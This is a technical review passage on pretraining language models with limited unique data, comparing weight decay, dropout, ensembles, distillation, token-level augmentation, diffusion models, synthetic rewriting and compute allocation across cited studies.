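Dropout can lower accuracy early in training, but developers can avoid some of this by switching it on later. A 783-million-parameter model that trained without dropout for the first 16 of its 256 epochs was more accurate early in training than one that used dropout throughout, and the two ended about equally accurate.

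Larger models need more dropout. At a rate of 10%, the accuracy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model still fell late in training, and the best rate was 20% or 30%. To save money, the group first tested five rates on a mixture-of-experts model with a similar total number of parameters, whose results almost matched the full model's. Those five runs and one run of the full model cost about $18,000, compared with $37,000 for five runs of the full model. With a tuned rate, performance kept improving with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, but it remained substantially worse than with training on fresh text.

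### Tuned weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, on top of the adjustment that fits the text. In the AdamW optimizer, it multiplies each parameter by

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a parameter by 0.01% per step, and a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks it by 0.32%. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up, so weight decay favours patterns that occur in many passages over details that occur in only one.

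Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go with 200 million unique tokens of filtered web text and no limit on compute. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Their standard recipe kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs. With this recipe, training for too many epochs raised the loss. A roughly tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one.

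They then also tuned weight decay, separately for each model size. They moved one setting at a time up or down a step until no single change lowered the loss. The table combines these results with the epoch counts that Kim and colleagues report for the standard recipe.

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Best epochs, weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best epochs, tuned weight decay |
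|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.3 | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

The best number of epochs doubled at every model size, though this estimate is coarse because the search tried only powers of two. Performance also went back to improving steadily with model size, even at 1.4 billion parameters, which is 140 times the size that 20 tokens per parameter would suggest for this corpus.

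Tuning each model size separately mattered. When the group applied the smallest model's weight decay of 0.8 to every size, larger models no longer always did better. Using 16 epochs for every size made the gains level off sooner. But when the text grew in proportion to the model, the best settings stayed near a weight decay of 0.8 and 16 epochs. Chai and Xiong likewise found that the turning point on web text hardly moved at a fixed ratio of text to model size, though in their runs it came at about four epochs.

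In runs with strong weight decay, the loss falls slowly at first and drops below that of ordinary runs only near the end of training, so a developer who compared them halfway would pick the wrong setting.

### When is strong weight decay worth its cost?

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with four strengths of weight decay. They measured its benefit by P, the constant that sets the size of the penalty in their simplest formula for repeated data, and its harm by the loss after a single pass.

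| Weight decay | P | Fitted floor of the loss, fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.007 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty from repeating data by about 70%, but it made the model worse when the training text was fresh. For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 5 billion fresh tokens, the fitted laws give a loss of 2.85 nats with a weight decay of 0.1 and 2.99 with 1.0.

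The text was the same and therefore no less predictable, so strong weight decay seems to have raised the floor by limiting what the model can learn from it. Some of this increase may be avoidable, because the group used one learning rate throughout, and Kim and colleagues found that stronger weight decay works best with a higher learning rate.

For the earlier example of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the turning point moves from about 8 epochs to about 13 with the constants for strong weight decay. The lowest loss falls only from 3.21 to 3.17, because the downside of strong weight decay cancels most of its benefit.

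Strong weight decay therefore helps only when a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times or train a large model on it. With 250 million unique tokens, the formula predicts that a weight decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10^18 operations. The group tested this at 10^19 operations by training the model that the formula predicted to be best for each setting. With a weight decay of 1.0, this was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs, which reached a perplexity of 20.34. With 0.1, it was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached 23.13, a difference in loss of about 0.13 nats.

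This pair supports the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, since the two models also differ in size and epoch count. The standard model was also much larger than the models used to fit the formula, so it may not have been the best choice for that setting.

The more unique text there is, the more compute it takes for strong weight decay to become the best setting. A weight decay of 1.0 became the best of the four settings at about 10^18 operations with 100 million unique tokens, but at 1.4 × 10^19 with 400 million. A developer who makes two or three passes over a corpus that is large for the model probably has little reason to use a weight decay this high.

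### Averaging several models

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with a different random starting point and data order. They averaged the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Varying only the starting point or only the data order gave most of the benefit of varying both.

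Earlier theoretical work suggests that ensembles may help because independently trained models learn different clues to the right answer. A text can contain several such clues, and a single model tends to learn only some of them. Training the models independently seems to matter, since ten models trained jointly as one network beat a single model by only 0.02 nats in an early test.

To compare ensembles with larger models, the group estimated how low each approach could go. With tuned weight decay, the loss of a single model followed

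L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The second term vanishes as N grows, so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model trained on these 200 million tokens with this method. This limit, or asymptote, is much higher than the floor in the Chinchilla law because the text is still limited. For ensembles, the excess above the limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of models.

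| Method | What grows without limit | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model with tuned weight decay | Parameters | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, settings tuned for one model | Number of models | 3.34 |
| The same ensemble, settings tuned for many models | Number of models | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | Number of models and parameters | 3.17 |

The best loss with the standard recipe was 3.75. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated minimum for a single model of any size.

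Large ensembles did best when each member was trained with twice the epochs and half the weight decay that were best for a single model. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.71 with the ensemble settings and 3.57 with its own best settings. Each member overfits more, but averaging removes enough of the resulting error to make the longer training worthwhile.

### How much of the data saving is extrapolation?

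Kim and colleagues calculate that the limit of 3.17 corresponds to a 5.17-fold saving in data. They ran the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens and fitted a curve to the best losses. According to this curve, the recipe needs about 1 billion unique tokens to reach 3.17. It already repeats its text, so the saving is relative to multi-epoch training, not a single pass.

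The conversion from loss to tokens stays within the tested range, but the loss of 3.17 comes from two extrapolations. For each model size, the group fitted a curve to ensembles of up to five models and extended it to infinitely many. It then fitted a second curve to the four resulting limits and extended that to infinitely large models. The second curve has three constants and only four points, so a good fit is weak evidence that its shape is right.

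The models that the group actually trained provide a better test:

- The best single model, with 1.4 billion parameters, saved 2.09 times the data, compared with 2.29 at the estimated limit.
- An ensemble of five such models saved 3.75 times the data, compared with 5.17 at the limit.

On the fitted data curve, the five-model ensemble had a loss of about 3.26, so about 0.49 of the 0.58-nat improvement over the standard recipe was measured directly and the other 0.09 was extrapolated. The saving looks more sensitive than the loss because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in the amount of text. An error of 0.02 nats in the limit would move the estimated saving to about 4.8 or 5.5.

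Training with three different random seeds changed the 3.43 limit by at most 0.02. The group didn't run this check on the 3.17 limit and advises readers to treat all the limits as rough estimates. The formula's shape is also unsettled, since Xu and colleagues fitted the group's tuned single-model runs more closely with SoftQ.

The evidence that the saving will persist on much larger corpora is far weaker. The savings were similar at all four corpus sizes, and the fitted curves have nearly the same exponents and floors, which implies that the saving stays constant as the corpus grows. But each curve again has three constants fitted to four points, and the largest corpus had 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than a modern pretraining corpus.

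### Do the gains carry over to tasks?

Kim and colleagues chose their methods by validation loss and only then tested the models on three sets of questions about school science and everyday physical reasoning. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by over 9% on average. With tuned weight decay, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 60.7% accuracy, and an ensemble of five models of that size averaged 64.4%. As the data was repeated more, validation loss worsened first, and task performance began to fall only at about twice as many epochs.

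The group also continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With the original settings, it averaged 30.6% on three mathematics tests. A smaller batch size, meaning fewer tokens per step, raised this to 34.5%, and repeating the text for four epochs raised it to 35.8%. An ensemble of eight models reached 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% of a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

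The paper calls this a 17.5-fold saving of data, but the run on the full dataset used the original, larger batch size. Some of the saving therefore comes from the batch size rather than from repetition or ensembling. Stronger weight decay didn't help here, so the pretraining result doesn't apply to every kind of training.

### Why averaging helps most late in training

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) studied how ensembles change the turning point, the number of epochs at which validation loss is lowest. They trained models on 10 million to 100 million unique tokens of FineWeb. For a model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, the turning point came after 9 to 14 epochs. On 100 million tokens, it fell from 21 epochs to 6 as models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters.

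The effect of model size agrees with other studies, but the effect of corpus size doesn't. The turning point came slightly earlier on larger corpora, whereas Kim and colleagues, like Chai and Xiong, found that more text allows more epochs. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in all these runs, which may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

On 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter models reached a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, which has about four times as many parameters as each model in the ensemble. Both had the same compute budget of 40 epochs, and each was measured at its best point. In similar comparisons with other model sizes, the ensemble's advantage was between 0.12 and 0.20 nats. The turning point also came later, in proportion to the number of models to the power 0.27, so four models delayed it by about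 45%.

None of these models used weight decay, which put the single large model at a disadvantage, because large models need it most. The ensemble's advantage is smaller against a well-regularised model. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, an ensemble of four 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of about 3.37, while a single 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay reached about 3.46.

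The theory explains the delay by splitting the error into two parts. Let S be the average squared error of one model, and X the average product of two models' errors on the same input. The error of an ensemble of K models is the average of K individual errors. Squaring that average gives K terms of size S and K × (K − 1) terms of size X, all divided by K², so

ensemble error = X + (S − X)/K

X is the error the models share, for example because they all trained on the same limited text. S − X comes from random differences between the models. Averaging four models removes three quarters of S − X and leaves X unchanged.

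Yang and colleagues calculated how both parts of the error change over many epochs in a simplified model where training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of random features. When the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, S eventually grows with the square root of training time, while X stays bounded. In this case, all the late growth in error comes from S, which averaging reduces, so an ensemble can train for longer before its error rises.

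Their language models show a similar pattern. The researchers trained 20 models on 20 million tokens and measured how much of the loss averaging could remove. Averaging K models shrank this part roughly in proportion to 1/K, as the theory predicts. During training, this part stayed about the same for the first 1,000 steps, or six to seven epochs, and had grown about tenfold by epoch 40.

The theory's exact predictions carry over less well. It predicts that the best training time for a large ensemble grows in proportion to K or K^(2/3), or doesn't grow at all, depending on how quickly the features lose importance. The measured exponent of 0.27 matches none of these. The late growth in the simplified model also depends on having exactly as many parameters as examples, and nobody knows how to translate that condition to a language model that learns its own features.

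### What ensembles cost

An ensemble of K models takes K times as much compute to train as one of its members, and K times as much compute and memory to use. A single model with K times as many parameters takes about as much compute per token as the ensemble, so an ensemble doesn't inherently need more compute than a larger model. But the best ensembles train for longer. With Kim and colleagues' ensemble settings, a 300-million-parameter member trains for 32 epochs, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model did best with 8. Four such members take about 3.4 times as much training compute as the larger model.

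Averaging the models' parameters instead of their predictions produces a single model of the original size. In the mathematics experiment, the average of eight models scored 41.3%, slightly more than the ensemble. But models trained from scratch performed close to chance after averaging. The difference is probably that models that start from the same pretrained network stay similar enough to average.

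Distillation can also reduce the compute needed at inference. The group had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained only on the original text. The new model thus kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and takes an eighth of the compute to run.

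A single model can also serve as the teacher. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 generated text, and a new model of the same size trained on both the original and generated text reached a loss of 3.43. Without the original text, the loss was 4.07, worse than the teacher's. Both distilled models did best with the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, perhaps because the generated text already limited overfitting.

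These savings at inference require much more training compute. Distilling the ensemble takes about 27 times as much compute as training the best single 300-million-parameter model, and distilling from one model takes about seven times as much. Of the 27, 16 go to training the eight teachers, 10 to training the new model and about 1 to generating the text. This may be worthwhile for a developer who expects to use a small model heavily, but in experiments of this size the extra compute reduced the loss by only 0.14 to 0.21 nats.

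## Does it help to change what the model sees on each pass?

Changing the text slightly on each pass helps when a model is trained on it many times, but over the first few passes it makes little difference or does harm. In direct tests on models with fewer than 400 million parameters, the benefit appeared somewhere between four and eight epochs. The gains are much smaller for models trained with well-tuned weight decay.

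When a passage is repeated exactly, the model faces the same prediction problems as before and can solve them from memory. If some words are missing or the passage is reworded, memory helps less, and the model has to rely on patterns that also hold in other text. Researchers have long applied this idea to image models by cropping, flipping and recolouring the training pictures.

### Why small changes hurt at first

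One of the mildest changes is to re-tokenize the text. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging short pieces of text into longer ones. If it skips some merges at random, the model gets the same characters split in different places. Chai and Xiong skipped 5% of merges while training models with 45 million parameters.

Another method is to replace some of the input tokens with random ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, did this to 15% of the input tokens, while the model still had to predict the correct next token. They trained their main model, which had 336 million parameters, on only 7.4 million unique tokens of Korean or Japanese web text. The table shows how much each method changed the loss, and negative numbers are improvements.

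| Epochs | Re-tokenizing, bits per byte | Replacement, Korean, nats | Replacement, Japanese, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | higher | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 4 | +0.010 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 8 | −0.022 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| 16 | −0.154 | not tested | not tested |

The replacement columns compare the lowest loss within each run, and the Korean result at eight epochs is uncertain by about 0.11. Re-tokenizing greatly reduced the harm from heavy repetition but didn't remove it. The loss at sixteen epochs was 0.054 bits per byte higher than at four with re-tokenizing, and 0.218 higher without it. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, which left a lot of overfitting for re-tokenizing to prevent.

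Shin and Kim explain why the cost comes first. Suppose each token depends only on the one before it, and let α be the probability that the token the model sees is genuine. The model's best prediction is then

α × (what usually follows this token) + (1 − α) × (how often each token occurs overall)

The second part pulls every prediction towards the corpus average. This makes the model less accurate from the first step, but the protection against overfitting helps only once overfitting begins. A model with more text per parameter overfits later, so it would probably need more passes before replacement helped more than it hurt.

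The tests used artificial sequences for which the lowest possible loss can be calculated. With plentiful data, replacement raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. With repeated data, it cut the rise in loss after the turning point by about 60%, except on the most predictable sequences, where it only did harm. With replacement, the models still memorised their training data and even reproduced more of it word for word, but memorising did less harm to their predictions on new text.

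### Combining several changes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared a wider range of changes. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, or half a token per parameter. They altered the text only during training and always measured the loss on ordinary next-token prediction.

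| Change during training | Lowest loss, nats | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Present half the passages backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half the passages to the end, as a gap-filling task | 3.947 | 16 |
| Sometimes predict a token up to five places ahead | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |
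| Replace 15%, reverse half and predict further ahead | 3.879 | 292 |

Random replacement worked better than hiding tokens, perhaps because the model has to work out from the context which tokens are wrong. Predicting further ahead helped when the targets stayed close to the next token. In the version in the table, the model predicted the next token for about 64% of passages. Predicting one or two places ahead equally often also helped, with a lowest loss of 3.890. But when the model predicted one to five places ahead equally often, the lowest loss was no better than without any change.

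The changes can also interfere with each other. Replacing 15% of tokens and predicting further ahead each lowered the loss by about 0.15 nats or more, but together they lowered it by only 0.02. Replacing tokens damages the nearby context that the model needs for the harder predictions. The best combination used a lower replacement rate, which avoided most of this interference.

Chen and colleagues say their methods allow productive training for hundreds of epochs. But only one combination of methods kept improving for that long, and its loss after 292 epochs was still higher than the loss simple replacement reached after 28. The number of useful epochs is a poor measure of success here, because a change that makes learning harder can delay the point where loss stops improving without lowering the loss reached.

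The ordinary model in this comparison was also easy to beat because it was trained with a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual value. Models with this little text per parameter do best with much higher weight decay.

### Masking on top of tuned weight decay

Xu and colleagues added masking to models whose weight decay, learning rate and epoch count they had already tuned. In their method, masked-input regularisation (MIR), the model processes each passage twice, once intact and once with a random share of its tokens hidden. It predicts the next token both times, and training minimises

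loss on the intact text + λ × loss on the masked text

where λ sets the weight of the second part. Keeping the intact text means that the model always practises the task it will later perform. The second run through the network takes extra compute at every step, but using the finished model costs no more than usual.

On 100 million unique tokens of web text, MIR lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with every random seed. The gain grew from about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. On code, MIR lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.020 nats. The gains on both web text and code are far smaller than the 0.1 to 0.2 nats that Chen and colleagues achieved over a weakly regularised model, so tuned weight decay seems to provide most of the benefit of changing the text.

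Xu and colleagues use their SoftQ law to estimate that training with MIR on 200 million to 400 million unique tokens is equivalent to training without it on 1.28 to 1.34 times as much unique text. The estimate compares the predicted losses of infinitely large models. On their curve, 1.3 times as much text lowers the loss by 0.08 to 0.09 nats, about three times the gain they measured from MIR for the largest model on 100 million tokens. They also used formulas of different shapes for the losses with and without MIR, so some of the estimated saving may come from the fits rather than from MIR.

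The largest model's results on practical tasks were mixed. Its accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions rose from 45% to 55%, but random guessing scores 50%, so the ordinary model did no better than chance. Accuracy on science questions rose from 57.8% to 60.0%, and most other differences were small.

It is unclear whether larger models benefit more. In Shin and Kim's experiments, the larger model benefited less. Replacement lowered the best loss on Korean web text by 0.15 nats at 134 million parameters and by 0.06 at 336 million. However, they used the same weight decay for both sizes, whereas Xu and colleagues tuned it for each.

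### Diffusion models tolerate far more epochs

A diffusion language model learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. For each training passage, the training program picks a share between 0 and 100% and hides that share of the tokens at random. To write text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

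A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, but it has only about L prefixes from which to predict the next token. A diffusion model therefore almost never trains on the same masked version of a passage twice, even after hundreds of passes over the data.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compares 100 diffusion models with 100 next-token models. The models had 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters and were trained for up to 800 epochs on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 nats after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Fitting the effective-data formula to both groups gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for next-token models. With an R* of 500, the average repeated token is worth about 0.91 of a fresh one after 100 epochs.

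In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with more text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, varying the number of unique tokens from 0.5 billion to 96 billion. The diffusion models overtook the next-token models on benchmarks when there were at most 1.5 billion unique tokens, or at least 64 epochs. With more unique tokens, they didn't overtake the next-token models before training ended. The crossover came sooner with larger models, up to 8 billion parameters.

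In the largest test, a diffusion model and a second model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code. The diffusion model overtook the other early in training on one pair of coding benchmarks, but only near the end on another pair.

Diffusion models eventually overfit too. In runs of up to 1,000 epochs, Ni and colleagues saw validation loss rise when a large model was trained on a small corpus. More text delayed the rise and more parameters made it start earlier, as in next-token models.

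### How much extra compute does diffusion need?

On fresh text, the usual estimate is that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as a next-token model to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar figure, 17.8, with the older method, which measures an upper limit on the diffusion model's loss. The figure fell to 12.8 when they calculated the loss exactly for the order in which the model fills in tokens when generating text.

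They reduced it further with a more efficient design that works through the text in blocks and fills gaps only within the current block. The multiple was 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 with blocks of four. But smaller blocks bring the model closer to ordinary next-token prediction, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the model still tolerates hundreds of epochs.

Under heavy repetition, the question is how much compute diffusion needs before it overtakes. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* gives a formula for this point:

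C = 192 × U^2.174

For 100 million unique tokens, this is about 5 × 10^19 operations, and each doubling of the text multiplies it by 4.5. For a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2 × 10^28 operations, nearly 80,000 times what a 50-billion-parameter model needs for a single pass over that text. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from corpora ten thousand times smaller.

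The formula may also overestimate the compute needed to reach the crossover. For 10 billion tokens it gives about 10^24 operations, but the Python models used only about 1.5 × 10^22 each, and the diffusion model came out ahead. That comparison doesn't test the formula directly, because it covered two models of the same size and measured code benchmarks instead of loss. Ni and colleagues preliminarily estimate that diffusion needs more than 100 times as much training compute to reach its full potential.

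### Were the next-token models a fair comparison?

Both diffusion studies kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 for the next-token models, even over dozens of epochs, which favours diffusion in the comparison. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that over 96 epochs, removing weight decay badly hurt next-token models but barely affected diffusion models, so next-token models depend much more on getting this setting right.

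The two groups tried other forms of regularisation. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports that neither masking inputs nor applying dropout to attention helped its next-token models. Ni and colleagues found that masking and dropout both helped, but that the next-token models still performed worse than diffusion models.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks.

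| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Next-token, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Next-token, with diffusion-style masking of inputs | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Next-token, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Masking the inputs of a next-token model gave almost the same score as full diffusion, so masking explains most of diffusion's advantage here. Stronger weight decay or dropout did better than either. Dropout in the attention layers, however, hardly improved the benchmarks, though it stopped the loss from rising. This may be why the earlier test of attention dropout was so discouraging. Gao and colleagues also used five unique tokens per parameter, compared with one in Ni and colleagues' dropout test, and diffusion's advantage shrinks with more unique text.

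Xu and colleagues tested the objection by measuring validation loss on 100 million tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1, their 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached 3.60 nats and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the next-token model 3.42. The losses were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

The remaining gap of 0.06 nats doesn't show that next-token prediction is better, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's loss. In the models that Wang and colleagues trained, exact scoring gave a loss about 0.05 nats lower. The comparison may also favor next-token prediction because Xu and colleagues tuned weight decay for the next-token model and then used the same value for diffusion.

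On corpora this small, most of diffusion's reported advantage in loss therefore came from comparing it with weakly regularised next-token models. Ni and colleagues' dropout and masking tests only partly address this, because they don't include strong weight decay. Nobody has repeated the larger comparisons, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, against next-token models with tuned weight decay.

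### Rewriting text instead of repeating it

A more thorough way to vary a passage is to have another language model rewrite it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) compared this with well-tuned repetition. They had 200 million tokens of web text and trained models with 300 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. The group then tuned the epoch count, weight decay and proportion of rewritten text.

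The best model trained only on the original text had a loss of 3.55 nats. With 32 rewrites of each document, the loss fell to 3.41. The group estimates that this matches the gain from having 1.48 times as much original text. They measured loss on ordinary web pages, so the gain doesn't come from testing the model on the rewriter's style. With rewrites, the model could also train for more passes over the original text before overfitting.

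Joining all the rewrites of a document, followed by the original, into one long document raised the estimated saving to 1.64. Another method, which splits the original into pieces and inserts machine-written reasoning that leads from each piece to the next, raised it to 1.80.

Rewriting takes a lot of compute at this scale. The 32 rewrites total about 3.7 billion tokens. Generating them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly ten times as much compute as training a 300-million-parameter model for 16 epochs on the original text.

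*Recycling the Web* (2025) includes a comparison on larger corpora. Its experiments kept the best tenth of a pool of web text. The table gives the results for models with 1 billion parameters.

| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tenth of the pool | 14 billion | 10 | 0.345 |
| The same, plus the best tenth of the rewritten text | 28 billion | 5 | 0.369 |
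| Best tenth of a pool twice as large | 28 billion | 5 | 0.356 |

Adding rewritten text helped more than adding the same amount of filtered web text. The order was the same for models with 7 billion parameters, which scored 0.456, 0.479 and 0.474. But this doesn't isolate the effect of new wording, because the selected rewrites may draw on pages that the original filter rejected, and the rewriting model may have improved the text as well as varied it.

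### Does the gain come from variety or from the rewriting model's knowledge?

Llama 3.1 had trained on far more than 200 million tokens before it rewrote anything, so it could have added facts or better explanations for the smaller model to learn from.

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) tested whether the rewriting model added information by measuring how similar in meaning the rewritten passages were to their originals. They were about as similar as pairs of genuine paraphrases, which suggests that the model added little. But an overall similarity score could easily miss a small added fact, and it can't show whether a clearer explanation made the passage easier to learn from.

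Joining the rewrites into long documents gives better evidence of a benefit that doesn't depend on outside knowledge. The short and long versions use the same kind of rewrites from the same model, so the increase from 1.48 to 1.64 must come from how the text is arranged. Outside knowledge can't be ruled out in this way for the inserted reasoning, and Kim and colleagues are more concerned that this method passes on the stronger model's abilities.

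The group's earlier work on self-distillation, where a model's generated text helps train a new model of the same size, supports the same conclusion. The first model had trained only on the original 200 million tokens, so it had no outside knowledge to pass on. The new model still beat the best single model trained on the original text by 0.14 nats, the same gain that 32 rewrites by Llama gave, so a gain of that size doesn't require outside knowledge. The two methods don't work identically, though, because rewriting still helped when the group combined it with ensembles, while self-distillation didn't.

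Another check is to use invented facts, which no rewriting model can already know. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching 20 such facts, one after another, to a 4-billion-parameter model. At the end, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first 19 facts if it had learned from varied examples, but only 2.9% if it had learned from repeated statements. Because the experiment used fine-tuning on only a few facts, it shows that variety can help a model retain information, but not how much variety would lower pretraining loss.

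Kim and colleagues expect rewriting to help even when the rewriting model has trained only on the same text as its student. They didn't train such a model, because one good enough to follow rewriting instructions would need far more text and compute than their experiments used.

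## With unique data fixed, should extra compute buy a larger model or more epochs?

Extra compute should go to both a larger model and more epochs at first, then mostly to a larger model after about four to six epochs. The best direct evidence comes from models with up to 2 billion parameters trained on at most a billion unique tokens, with ordinary weight decay or none. Published formulas give different splits, but the loss changes so little near the best split that the difference only matters when compute is very large relative to the available text.

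Since C = 6 × N × R × U, fixing the compute C and the unique tokens U also fixes N × R, the product of model size and epochs. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the product is about 6.7 billion. A developer could train a model with 700 million parameters for about ten epochs, one with 2.2 billion for about three, or anything in between. Doubling the compute doubles the product, and the developer has to decide whether to increase model size, epochs or both.

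### Three recommendations

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend using extra compute for both a larger model and more epochs, with epochs growing slightly faster than model size. They trained 93 models on 100 million unique tokens, and fewer on 400 million and 1.5 billion. With 100 million tokens, the best model size for a single pass was about 7 million parameters, but the lowest losses came with roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs. Epochs should grow faster because, in their formula, excess parameters lose value sooner than repeated tokens. An added parameter falls to 37% of its original value once the model is about six times the best size for one pass, while a repeated token falls that far only at about the sixteenth epoch.

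Lovelace and colleagues recommend the opposite beyond a certain amount of compute: a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

Chai and Xiong recommend growing size and epochs together, each roughly as the square root of compute. Their fitted formula keeps the number of training tokens per parameter nearly constant. If that number is τ, then R × U = τ × N, and substituting this into the compute formula gives

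N = √(C/(6τ)) and R = τ × N/U

The best τ was between 16 and 24, slightly below the 25 that the same fit gives for fresh text. The formula also predicts that extra compute eventually stops lowering the loss. The lowest predicted loss comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion.

### The 25-billion-token test

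Muennighoff and colleagues tested their advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. The Chinchilla law, with the constants they used, gave 8.7 billion parameters, which allowed about seven epochs. Their own formula gave 6.3 billion parameters, 27% fewer, and 9.7 epochs. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

It also scored higher on the 19 language tasks, with an average of 25.9 against 23.5. Without the 56-question task that distorted the group's other averages, the gap shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.9.

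Lovelace and colleagues traced the advice behind this test to the same poorly fitting constants for fresh text that had distorted R*. When they refitted those constants, the one that controls how quickly excess parameters lose value rose from 5.3 to 3,294, so extra parameters kept almost all their value. Repeated tokens still lost value, so the optimal model under the corrected formula was larger and trained for fewer epochs than under the Chinchilla law.

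The reanalysis is consistent with the measured result, because it also changes the optimal model size under the Chinchilla law. With the constants Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the older C4 runs, the best model for this much compute on fresh text has about 5.5 billion parameters rather than 8.7 billion. Allowing for repetition raises that to about 6 billion. The corrected formula therefore also predicts that the 6.3-billion-parameter model would have the lower loss, by about 0.003 nats.

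The test shows that 8.7 billion parameters was too many for this budget. It does not show that repetition makes extra epochs a better use of compute than a larger model, because the larger model would probably have been too big even with unlimited text. The effect of repetition would be hard to test at this budget, since the corrected formula predicts a loss at 5.5 billion parameters only about 0.0005 nats higher than at the best size.

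Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that Meta should have trained Galactica with 40 billion parameters for 12.75 epochs instead of 120 billion for 4.25, and the corrected constants also give a best size of about 40 billion. The original and corrected constants give different results only under heavier repetition. With 25 billion unique tokens and ten times the compute of the test, the best model has roughly 19 billion parameters trained for 33 epochs under the original constants, and roughly 26 billion trained for 24 under the corrected ones.

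### Training what each formula recommends

Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each of three formulas recommended for the same text and compute. Lower perplexity is better.

| Unique tokens | Compute | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 280 million | 12 | 25.31 |
| | | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.91 |
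| | | Four-constant penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.90 |
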